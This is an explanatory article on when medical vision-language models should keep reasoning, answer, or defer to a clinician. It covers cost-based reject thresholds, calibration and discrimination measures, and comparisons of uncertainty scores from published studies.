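# When a medical AI model should stop reasoning or defer to a clinician: estimating uncertainty and acting on it

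## The choice between reasoning further, answering and deferring

A medical vision-language model (medical VLM) takes a medical image and a written question and answers in text. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A hospital that uses one has to decide which answers to rely on and which cases a clinician should read instead. If the model reasons in steps, the hospital also needs a rule for when the reasoning should end. The usual design for deferring is a gate, which accepts an answer only if its confidence score clears a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a clinician. The score is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Engineers have studied this idea since the 1950s as the reject option, and machine-learning researchers also call it selective prediction.

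In an invented case, a patient in an emergency department is short of breath and has a chest X-ray taken with a portable machine. A doctor asks the model whether the X-ray shows a pneumothorax (air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall). Partway through its chain of thought, the model has described a thin line near the top of the left lung. The line could be the edge of a collapsed lung or a fold of skin pressed against the detector, which can look much the same when the patient is lying down. The model can now reason further, for instance by checking whether the fine markings of lung tissue continue beyond the line. It can also answer yes or no, or it can give no answer (abstention) and pass the X-ray to a radiologist (deferral).

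### Halting and deferring are separate decisions

Halting means ending the chain of thought and either answering or deferring. The decision to halt depends on whether more reasoning would help, while the decision to defer depends on whether the current answer is good enough to use. A single confidence score can drive both decisions, as when a model reasons until its score passes 0.9 and then answers. This rule fails on a film where the line is blurred, because the score never reaches 0.9 and the model keeps reasoning when it should have halted early and deferred. Fixed-depth reasoning, which runs to the same preset length on every case, avoids the endless chain but reasons for just as long on the blurred film as on the clear one.

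Letting a model reason for longer can help it reach an answer without making its stated confidence a reliable guide to when it should defer. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight vision-language models could tell if single brain MRI slices showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and had each model state its confidence from 0 to 100. The reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B answered only 66.8% of the slices when its output was limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), because many chains of thought hit the limit before reaching an answer. With 8,192 tokens it answered more than 99%. On the slices it answered under both limits, the share of abnormal slices it caught changed by less than one percentage point. Even with the higher limit, no threshold on its stated confidence selected a group of answers with an error rate of 5% or less among the slices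 from glioma patients. The researchers searched for a threshold after seeing the results, which favours the model, so their failure to find one is strong evidence that its stated confidence could not keep errors that low on these slices. However, the answer key came from tumour outlines drawn on several scan types together, so a few of the "errors" may be fair readings of the one slice shown.

### When an answer is good enough

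C. K. Chow, working at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters printed on cheques, derived the best rule for rejecting a doubtful character in 1957 and studied its trade-offs in a second paper in 1970. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints both. The argument takes a few lines. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a clinician's review, and let a right answer cost nothing. Answering then costs (1 − p) × E on average. Deferring costs R, whatever p is. Answering is the cheaper course when (1 − p) × E is no more than R, which rearranges to:

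p ≥ 1 − R/E

If an error is as bad as 50 reviews, R/E is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.98. A model with a 95% chance of being right about the pneumothorax should then defer, because answering has an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 reviews, while deferring uses one. If an error is only as bad as five reviews, the threshold drops to 0.80. The rule depends only on which side of the threshold p falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.80, it makes no difference whether p exceeds 0.88 or 0.96.

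Chow's 1957 version set a separate penalty for each kind of misreading, and on the chest film a missed pneumothorax is plainly worse than a false alarm. If a miss carries 50 times the penalty of a review and a false alarm carries five times, the model may answer "no" only when the probability of "no" is at least 0.98, but it may answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is at least 0.80. If both errors carry the same penalty and a review carries more than half of it, the model never defers a yes-or-no question to the clinician, because the likelier answer always has at least an even chance of being right.

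Two further results follow when p is accurate. With a threshold of 0.98, every accepted answer has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers cannot exceed 2%. The 1970 paper that Agrawala reprints also describes the trade-off at the margin, where the next 100 cases sent for review would contain about two errors. Avoiding those two errors offsets the 100 reviews because each error counts as much as 50 reviews.

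The rule depends on p, which nobody can observe, so the system must use a score as an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For medical VLMs, the errors are large and tend toward overconfidence. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun (2026) tested three model families, ranging from 2 to 38 billion parameters, on three sets of questions about medical images and found overconfidence that neither larger models nor different prompts removed. A score of 0.98 from such a model is therefore not enough to justify answering. The rule also assumes that the clinician's reading is correct, which is sometimes false.

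### When another step is worth its cost

Chow's machine could only accept or reject, but a model that reasons in steps can also reason further before choosing. Under the same losses, it should take another step only if that step is expected to reduce the loss from the final decision by more than the step itself adds.

Suppose p is 0.90 for "yes, pneumothorax" and an error still counts as a loss of 50 reviews. Answering now has an expected loss of five reviews and deferring has a loss of one, so if the model stops here it should defer. Suppose also that the film is sharp this time, so checking the lung markings beyond the line could be decisive. The check has a 40% chance of raising p to 0.99 and a 60% chance of lowering it to 0.84, which keeps the average at 0.90, as it must be if 0.90 was accurate. The model would answer at 0.99, with an expected loss of half a review, and defer at 0.84,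 with a loss of one. The expected loss after the check is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 reviews, which is 0.2 less than deferring immediately. The check is worth making if the loss from the extra computing and delay is less than 0.2 reviews.

On a blurred film, the same check might move p only to 0.93 or 0.87, with equal probability. The model would defer in either case, so the check has no benefit and the model should defer immediately without running it.

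Both films began at p = 0.90. The current value of p determines whether to answer or defer if the model stops now, but whether it should stop also depends on how far the next step could move p and whether that could take it across the threshold. Another step can therefore be justified even for a model already above 0.98, if the step has a fair chance of exposing a mistake. Looking only one step ahead can end the reasoning too soon, since two steps may together change a decision that neither would change alone. The full rule compares stopping now with the best plan over all remaining steps, which is much harder to compute.

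### What more reasoning cannot supply

Machine-learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Before the coin lands, nobody can do better than even odds. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question.

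Both kinds of uncertainty can occur with the chest film. The uncertainty comes from the data if the patient moved during the exposure, because the pixels along the line then fit a skin fold about as well as a lung edge. It comes from the model's training if the model has seen few films of patients lying down. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, demonstrated the second kind with a small experiment on heart disease. They resampled one patient dataset 1,000 times, fitted a simple risk model to each sample, and measured how much the predictions for two patients varied. The average risks were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviations were 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points. They suggested flagging the patient with the wider spread as needing more information before a decision.

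In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) made a related distinction between two reasons for abstaining. One is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer in some region of the data, perhaps because the input lacks a deciding feature. The other is novelty, where the case looks too unlike the training data.

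More reasoning can't fix these problems, because a chain of thought draws only on the film, the question and what the model learned in training. Unless the system can also look up records or order tests, a longer chain can't sharpen a blurred edge or supply the result of a CT scan that nobody has done. Longer reasoning is justified when the doubt might be resolved by connecting information the model already has. For example, if the film shows lung markings beyond the line, and the model learned in training that such markings are evidence against a pneumothorax, a few more steps may bring the two together.

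Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what new information is available, which the textbook division into reducible (epistemic) and irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty leaves out. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that two overlapping groups can separate cleanly once the data include one more feature. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty can persist however much data of the same kind is added. In its construction, a hidden coin flip decides the answer in one setting, but all the training data come from another setting where the flip leaves no trace. The uncertainty comes entirely from missing knowledge, yet more of the same data never reduces it, while a single observation from the first setting removes it completely. The theorem is about training data, not medicine, but the chest film presents a similar problem, since examining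 it further may be useless when one CT scan would settle the question. Deferral can therefore provide more than a second opinion, because the radiologist can order a different kind of evidence and the model, which has only the film, cannot.

### Measuring a confidence score on ten answers

Researchers commonly use four measures to judge whether a score is fit to guide these decisions. Suppose that the model answers ten questions about chest films and gets seven right. It gives six of the answers a confidence of 0.9, and five of those are right. It gives the other four a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right. The system accepts any answer with a score of at least 0.8 and defers the rest. Repeated scores like these are realistic, since most of the models that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested gave the same confidence, such as 0.90, to hundreds of slices.

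Coverage is the share of all cases that the model answers itself, here 60% (six of ten). Selective error is the error rate among those answers, here 17% (one of six). Without the gate, the error rate would have been 30%. Both coverage and selective error are needed to judge a system, because it can reach almost any error rate by answering very few cases.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. The model was right 83.3% of the time when its confidence was 0.9, a gap of 6.7 percentage points, and half the time when its confidence was 0.6, a gap of 10 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of answers in each group. The 0.9 group had 60% of the answers and the 0.6 group had 40%, so the ECE is 0.6 × 6.7 + 0.4 × 10, or about 8 percentage points.

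Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 right-wrong pairs. The right answer's score is higher in ten pairs, the same in nine and lower in two, so the AUROC is 14.5/21, or 0.69, compared with 0.5 expected from random ranking.

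A score can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. The table shows two other sets of scores for the same ten answers.

| Score | Seven right answers | Three wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | five at 0.9, two at 0.6 | one at 0.9, two at 0.6 | 8% | 0.69 |
| Constant | all at 0.70 | all at 0.70 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Overconfident but well ordered | all at 0.99 | all at 0.98 | 30% | 1.00 |

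The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers are right, but it can't help decide which answers to accept because any threshold accepts all ten or none. The overconfident score is badly calibrated but ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a threshold of 0.985 would accept only the seven right answers. Chow's threshold of 0.98 would accept all ten. Finding the better threshold requires a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases kept out of training and used to set or check a threshold. Rescaling the scores does not fix poor ranking. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues note that any correction that keeps the scores in the same order does not change the largest coverage a threshold can reach within a given error limit.

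*MedJev* (2026) reports measured results for a medical image model that scores each candidate answer directly instead of writing free text. Over 36,286 test examples, its ECE was 6.18%. The model was right 62.33% of the time when it answered every case, and 92.67% of the time on the 14.4% of cases where it was most confident, so its score is clearly informative. But if one error counts as much as 50 clinician reviews, the 7.3% error rate on those confident cases is equivalent to 3.7 reviews per case, and deferring even these cases would be better on average. The model can answer a useful share of cases only if errors count for much less. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a study of confidence in medical image models, adds that a model that ranks its decisions well "is not thereby safe to deploy", because how people behave when a system defers to them remains an open question.

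### Early work in medicine, and the term "meta-cognitive"

For a long time medical AI made little use of the reject option. When Kompa and colleagues called in 2021 for medical models that can say "I don't know", they pointed out that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. They described a training objective that uses Chow's penalties of zero for a right answer, one for a wrong answer, and a fixed value in between for abstaining. They also said that an abstention should lead to seeking further human expertise or collecting more data.

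Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) ran a well-known early test of deferral with a large language model in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*. They gave Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM the MedQA questions, which follow the style of the US medical licensing exam. They sampled 41 chains of thought for each question and withheld the answer when too few of them agreed on it. When they deferred 45% of the questions, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

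The paper reports 67.6% accuracy on MedQA without deferral, but that run used 11 chains per question, so it is not strictly comparable with the 41-chain run. If overall accuracy was about the same with 41 chains, roughly half of the withheld answers were right, and doctors would have to review many questions the model had answered correctly. The selective error of 17.5% is also far above the 2% required when a wrong answer is counted as 50 times as bad as a deferral. The researchers called the analysis preliminary. It tested only deferral, because every question received 41 chains and there was no rule for stopping earlier.

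A confidence score can come from agreement between repeated answers, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, or the percentage it gives when prompted to rate its confidence. Some researchers instead train a separate component, often described as "meta-cognitive", to estimate from the model's internal state (the numbers that the network computes as it works) whether its current answer is likely to be right. This meta-cognitive estimator learns from past cases with known answers which patterns in those numbers tend to go with mistakes. Psychologists use "metacognition" for a person's judgement of their own thinking, but the term here does not imply that the model is aware of anything.

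Hendrickx and colleagues call this a dependent rejector because it uses information from the model whose answers it screens. A separated rejector uses only the input. It could reject a knee X-ray sent to a chest model by mistake, but it cannot detect that the model is likely to misread a line near the top of a lung. A dependent rejector can, provided that the signal it uses tracks the model's errors. An estimate of whether the current answer is right bears directly on whether to defer, but deciding whether to stop reasoning also requires a forecast of how that estimate would change with further reasoning.

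## Scoring the model's uncertainty about one answer

A gate needs a confidence score for every answer. The scores that take the least compute come from the same run that produces the answer, while others need ten or more runs, or an extra component trained on labelled cases. Scores based on the written answer can be used with any hosted model, but others need the probabilities behind the answer, which some services withhold. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on medical exam questions and had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models for this reason.

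Suppose the chest film now comes with a multiple-choice question. Is the thin line near the top of the left lung (A) the edge of a collapsed lung, (B) a skin fold, (C) the border of the shoulder blade or (D) a tube lying on the patient?

### The probability of the answer's own words

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the answer is a letter, the answer-token probability is simply the probability of the chosen letter:

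confidence = p(chosen letter | image, question, text written so far)

Researchers often use the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, −ln p, as an uncertainty score. A probability of 0.6 gives a score of 0.51, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Calculating the score requires access to token probabilities but adds almost no computation, because the model already computes them.

An answer written as a sentence has no single token to score. One remedy is to average over all T tokens:

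average uncertainty = (1/T) × Σ −ln p(token)

The average can hide doubt about the diagnosis when the other tokens are routine wording. If the letter A has a probability of 0.6 and four further tokens have 0.99 each, the average is 0.11, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.90. Using only the least likely token reveals the doubt, but that token may reflect a choice of phrasing, such as "subtle" instead of "faint". Adding the logarithms without dividing by T makes long answers look more uncertain because each extra token adds to the total.

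Evidence from medical text fits this account. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had ten open models write full answers to 1,810 clinical questions and computed the scores over the whole text. Both the average and the sum were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, and both were badly calibrated. Bentegeac and colleagues had nine text models answer 2,522 US licensing exam questions with a letter in a fixed template, and scored only the letter. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 for the small model Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o. The two studies used different models and questions, so the choice of tokens may not explain all of the difference in results.

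For GPT-4o, the best threshold on the letter's probability accepted 79% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. Since the model was right 89% of the time, its coverage was about 72% with a selective error of 2%, just within the limit that applies when an error counts as much as 50 reviews. The researchers picked the threshold on the same questions they used to test it, which makes the result look better than it should. For four of the nine models, the best thresholds rounded to 100%, so a usable threshold may depend on differences in the second or third decimal place.

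The letter's probability measures how likely that letter is to come next in the text, which can have little to do with the patient. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) turned the records of 660 hospital patients into text, asked two models whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure, and then compared the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" options. The AUROC for telling patients with a disease from those without it averaged 0.50, and every probability lay between 0.323 and 0.337. Both models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, are old, and their task, estimating a risk from laboratory values, is harder to do from text patterns than answering an exam question.

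A chain of thought can also distort the score. Once the model has written "so this is a collapsed lung", it gives the matching option, A, a probability near 1, whatever the X-ray shows.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence needs only the model's written output. The system asks the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, either along with the answer or in a second prompt that shows the model what it answered, and then divides the number by 100. The method's main advantage is that clinicians can read the result directly.

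The nine models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested stated their confidence mostly in multiples of five, with medians of 90 to 100. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, and the answer letter's probability scored higher for every model. Small models can be worse. On general benchmarks, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

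On one nursing exam, such a score would have caught few errors. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) tested four systems on 237 questions and counted a confidence of 8 or more as high. Between 88% and 94% of the wrong answers had high confidence. GPT-4o gave a high score to 67 of its 71 wrong answers. Deferring every answer scored below 8 would have sent five questions to a person and caught only the other four errors.

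Newer models state their confidence more accurately, at least on average. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on 2,000 text questions from Indian medical exams, 100 in each of 20 specialties. GPT-5 was the most accurate at 91.1%, with an ECE of 6.3 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy at 90.4% but fifth in calibration, with an ECE of 9.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was third in accuracy at 88.6% and had the lowest ECE, at 6.0 points. GPT-4o had the highest ECE, at 12.7 points, although GPT-5-nano was slightly less accurate.

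A hospital that chose the more accurate of two models could therefore get worse-calibrated confidence scores. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to mean much, since even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of a few points by chance in a specialty with only 100 questions. Gemini's drop from second to fifth is better evidence. Calibration also varied by subject, with average ECE ranging from 4.1 points on skin questions to 14.1 on social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues did not report discrimination, so a low ECE here could come from a nearly constant score.

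The results are worse on medical images. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-4B, Google's small open medical VLM, for its confidence on three sets of image questions. Its accuracy was 71%, 46% and 24%, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.49. The ECE rose from 15 to 45 to 66 points because its stated confidence stayed high as accuracy fell.

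A follow-up question can produce a finer score. The system shows the model its answer, asks whether the answer is right, and reads the probability of the word "yes" instead of the word itself:

confidence = p("yes") / (p("yes") + p("no"))

This version rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one, and some researchers use p("yes") alone. Xia and colleagues did so for medical VLMs in a 2024 benchmark, with the follow-up "Are you sure you accurately answered the question?", as Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*. The score needs token probabilities and a short second run. It avoids the bunching at round numbers, but the same network produces and scores the answer, so a model that has never learned to recognize a skin fold will probably give its own mistake a high score. Xia and colleagues used simple measures, such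 as the share of overconfident answers, so their results can't show whether this score ranks errors better than the probability of the answer letter.

### Asking the same question several times

Sampling agreement needs only written answers, but it multiplies the computing. The system runs the question N times with some randomness in the choice of words and counts how often each answer appears. If n(y) is the count for answer y, then:

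agreement = largest n(y) / N

Suppose that ten runs on the chest film give "collapsed lung" seven times, "skin fold" twice and "shoulder blade" once. The agreement is 0.7. It ignores how the other three answers split, which entropy takes into account:

entropy = −Σ (n(y)/N) × ln(n(y)/N)

The entropy of the 7–2–1 split is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Splits of 7–3 and 7–1–1–1 have the same agreement, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94 nats. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero.

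Free-text answers need one more step, because "collapsed lung" and "pneumothorax" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the sampled answers by meaning and then compute the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. The grouping needs a second model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and its mistakes affect the score. With lettered options, the answers are already grouped by letter, so semantic entropy is the entropy of the letter counts. Testoni and Calixto found semantic entropy the strongest of the scores they compared on clinical text, but it required ten runs per question.

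Instead of sorting answers into groups, a system can measure how far apart they lie. An encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If xᵢ is the embedding of answer i and x̄ is the average of all N embeddings, two published scores are:

EigenEmbed = (1/N) × Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Radial Dispersion Score = Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖₁

EigenEmbed averages the squared distances from the centre, and the Radial Dispersion Score adds up the absolute differences. Both depend heavily on the encoder. If the encoder represented the three diagnoses as vectors of length one at right angles to one another, the 7–2–1 split would have an EigenEmbed score of 0.46. If it placed "collapsed lung" and "skin fold" at the same point, perhaps because both phrases occur in similar reports, the score would drop to 0.18. Fazla and colleagues found that EigenEmbed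 had an AUROC of 0.49 on the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a general-purpose encoder, and that switching to a biomedical encoder raised it to 0.59.

A hybrid score called PRO (Probability Only) samples several answers, rescales the probabilities the model gives to each whole answer so that they add up to one, and takes their entropy. An implementation has to merge duplicates first, because ten identical answers would otherwise have equal shares and the highest possible entropy.

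All the sampling scores miss errors that the model makes every time. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 text questions to provoke such errors. One describes a patient with no brain who takes a blood thinner, which in most exam questions leads to a bleed in the brain. Five physicians averaged 66% correct, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 52%. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days to make the answers vary. Even the best models were overconfident when agreement among their answers was used as the measure of confidence. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 got 40% wrong in at least 11 of the 15 runs.

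### Eight scores compared on clinical images

Fazla and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on medical images. Their 1,680 questions had two to five options each and covered eight kinds of image, including CT, MRI, X-ray and microscopy, with 210 questions per kind. Twelve VLMs answered every question ten times, with the options in up to four orders. The researchers computed eight scores: the probability of the chosen option's label, the average and maximum versions over all tokens, sampling agreement, semantic entropy, PRO and the two embedding scores. They did not include stated confidence or the probability of "yes".

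The table gives part of the result. The last column shows the lowest and highest ECE that each model had across the eight scores.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, label probability | AUROC, sampling agreement | ECE, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 44–59% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 13–29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 17–34% |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 0.49 | 0.55 | 15–45% |
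| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 35.5% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 21–33% |
| LLaVA-OV-8B | 42.8% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 15–44% |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 19–53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 17–33% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 19–49% |
| Molmo-72B | 35.2% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 11–44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 20–31% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 39–43% |

The label's probability was the best score, or statistically tied with the best, on 11 of the 12 models. Scoring the label alone often beat averaging over the whole answer by a wide margin. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, the AUROC was 0.67 for the label alone and 0.59 for the whole answer. Semantic entropy and plain agreement performed almost identically here, never differing by more than 0.004 in AUROC.

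Even so, the highest AUROC in the comparison was only 0.72. All twelve models also got more than half the questions wrong, so a gate would have had to reject most of their answers to reach a low selective error.

The ranking by calibration was different. Fazla and colleagues describe the two medical models, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B, as the worst calibrated overall. They were clearly the worst on the label's probability, with ECEs of 56 and 53 points, while no other model exceeded 40. But averaged over all eight scores, GPT-4.1-Mini's ECE was 41 points and MedGemma-27B's was 32, so medical training does not fully explain the poor calibration.

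These ECE figures also depend on how the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the scores have no natural upper limit, so they divided each one by a near-maximum value from 1,000 other questions. A label probability of 0.6 therefore did not necessarily count as 60% confidence. A different conversion would change the ECE but barely affect the AUROC.

The uncertainty scores were mostly better where the model was more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69% of the MRI questions correctly, and its scores there were best calibrated and best at separating right answers from wrong ones. On endoscopy and histopathology (tissue under a microscope), its accuracy was 34% and 32%, every score had an AUROC of about 0.60 or less, and the ECE was around 40 points. The scores were therefore weakest on the kinds of images the model most often got wrong, where a hospital would most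 want a warning. Some of this weakness may be unavoidable, because when a model is guessing, nothing in its output distinguishes lucky right answers from wrong ones.

Uncertainty scores usually separate correct from incorrect answers better where the model is more accurate, but there are exceptions. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the eight image types was at least 0.5 for 74 of the 96 pairings of a model with a score, though each correlation had only eight data points. It was −0.5 for Molmo-7B when the score was the label's probability. In medical text, Bentegeac and colleagues also found better discrimination in more accurate models. However, Testoni and Calixto got their highest AUROC for semantic entropy from the smallest model they tested, Llama-3.2-3B. That model answered only about half of the obstetrics questions correctly, and its calibration was among the worst.

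### When the right answer is not on the list

Exam questions always include the right option, but a hospital's question about an X-ray may not. The line near the lung could be a fold in the bedsheet, which none of the four options covers. Fazla and colleagues tested this by changing their questions in two ways. In one version, they kept the right answer and added the option "None of the options is correct". In the other, they replaced the right answer with that option, which made it the correct choice.

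Adding the option lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points and barely changed calibration. Replacing the right answer cut accuracy by 12 to 33 points, and a useful uncertainty score should have risen to match. Instead, LLaVA-v1.6-34B lost 26 points of accuracy while the average uncertainty from its label probability fell by about one point on a 100-point scale. The ECE rose for every model with every score. Average uncertainty came closest to matching the loss with sampling agreement on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, where it rose by 11 points as accuracy fell by 16, but the same score hardly changed on GPT-4.1-Mini.

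The label's probability also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its AUROC, calculated by subtracting the reported changes from the original figures, was below 0.5 for eight of the twelve models, so their wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than their right ones. A likely cause is that the only right answer was now "none", which the models seldom chose, while the wrong options were familiar diagnoses. A confidence gate set on ordinary questions would have let many of these errors through.

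The scores on the original questions were more informative. Among the answers that were right at first, the more uncertain ones were more likely to turn wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the label's probability predicted these reversals with an AUROC of 0.80 when "none" was an extra option and 0.65 when it replaced the right answer. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the figures were 0.77 and 0.63. A low score can therefore mark even a right answer as fragile, which is a reason to defer it to a clinician. But 0.65 is a weak signal, and in 12 of the 96 pairings the score did about as badly as, or worse than, a baseline that makes the same prediction for every answer. Fazla and colleagues do not consider the score reliable enough to predict individual reversals.

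### Training a gate on several models

The scores so far use fixed formulas. A gate can also learn from labelled cases which combinations of signals tend to accompany errors. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues built such a gate for medical images in *DEGRE* (2026). Their system uses an ensemble of three or five image classifiers, trained separately for the same task, and needs no language model. For each image x it computes a weighted average p̄ of the classifiers' probabilities and derives two signals from it:

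confidence = largest p̄(class)

disagreement = −Σ p̄(class) × ln p̄(class)

A small neural network uses the two signals to estimate the chance that the ensemble is wrong. The researchers trained it on images held out from the classifiers' training, labelling them by whether the ensemble got them right. The training penalises confident mistakes and the squared difference between the predicted chance of error and the outcome. The system defers an image when the predicted chance of error exceeds a threshold.

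Nguyen Hong and colleagues tested DEGRE on twelve public sets of CT, MRI and X-ray images. They measured the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective error over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. DEGRE's AURC was on average 68.2% lower than that of a standard ensemble that thresholds its highest probability. With five classifiers on a set of COVID-19 chest X-rays, both systems were right on about 99.7% of the images they accepted, but DEGRE rejected 4.3% of all images and the standard ensemble rejected 9.5%. On CT scans for bleeding in the skull, DEGRE with three classifiers had an AURC of 0.003, compared with 0.022 for the standard ensemble with five.

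DEGRE with five classifiers cut the AURC from 0.033 to 0.009 on a set of head CTs, but the set was too small for this to be strong evidence of a gain. The reported percentages fit a test set of 30 scans, of which DEGRE accepted 28 and the standard ensemble 25, with two errors each. The second signal is also a poor measure of disagreement, because it reaches its maximum when all five classifiers agree that the probability of a bleed is 0.5.

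In a two-class task, both signals are functions of the same number, so the gate uses no more information than a threshold on confidence. It could then improve the ranking only if errors were sometimes more common at higher confidence. The abstract of *DEGRE* describes disagreement as variance between the classifiers, which would add information, but the printed formula does not compute that variance. The researchers warn that the gate depends on the quality of its validation images and can fail when new images differ from them.

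The same idea works without an ensemble. Testoni and Calixto trained a simple regression on three features of a chain of thought: its length, how many questions it contained and how often "Wait" appeared. They fitted it on 40% of their clinical text questions and tested it on the rest. For the two reasoning models they tried, the regression came close to semantic entropy in discrimination and calibration, using one run instead of ten. Meta-cognitive estimators use the model's internal state rather than the text of its reasoning.

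### Choosing a score

If the system can read token probabilities and the answers come from a fixed list, the first score to try is the probability of the answer's label. It requires one run and had the best record in both the image and the text comparisons. The prompt should fix where the label appears so that the system can score that token alone.

When a hosted model returns only text, an engineer can use either sampling agreement or stated confidence. Agreement had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.07 lower than the label's probability on ten of the twelve models that Fazla and colleagues tested, and it takes about ten times as much computing, although the runs can go in parallel. Stated confidence takes far less computing, but the engineer should first check on labelled cases that the numbers vary enough to be useful. Free-text findings, such as a paragraph of a radiology report, need semantic entropy,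 because neither a single token's probability nor a simple count of matching answers can measure their uncertainty.

A trained gate makes sense for a hospital with several hundred or more labelled cases from its own scanners, including enough errors to learn from. A model that is wrong on 5% of cases makes only 25 errors in 500, which is few even for a gate with two inputs.

The choice of score also depends on its purpose. Deferral depends mainly on ranking answers by uncertainty, whereas a percentage on a clinician's screen must itself be accurate. Fazla and colleagues suggest PRO or the Radial Dispersion Score for display, but every score had an ECE above 10 points on all twelve models, so none is accurate enough to show without correction.

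An engineer should check the model's accuracy before making any of these choices, and can measure it separately for each kind of image and question. Where the model does little better than guessing, it is safer to send every case of that kind to a clinician, regardless of the score.

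## How longer reasoning changes accuracy and confidence

When a confidence score is low, the system can defer the case to a clinician or let the model reason for longer. Longer reasoning is worthwhile only if it makes the answers more accurate and the score can still separate right answers from wrong ones afterwards. Chain-of-thought reasoning has often lowered accuracy on medical images, and it has made some confidence scores much less informative on general images.

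### Accuracy with and without a chain of thought

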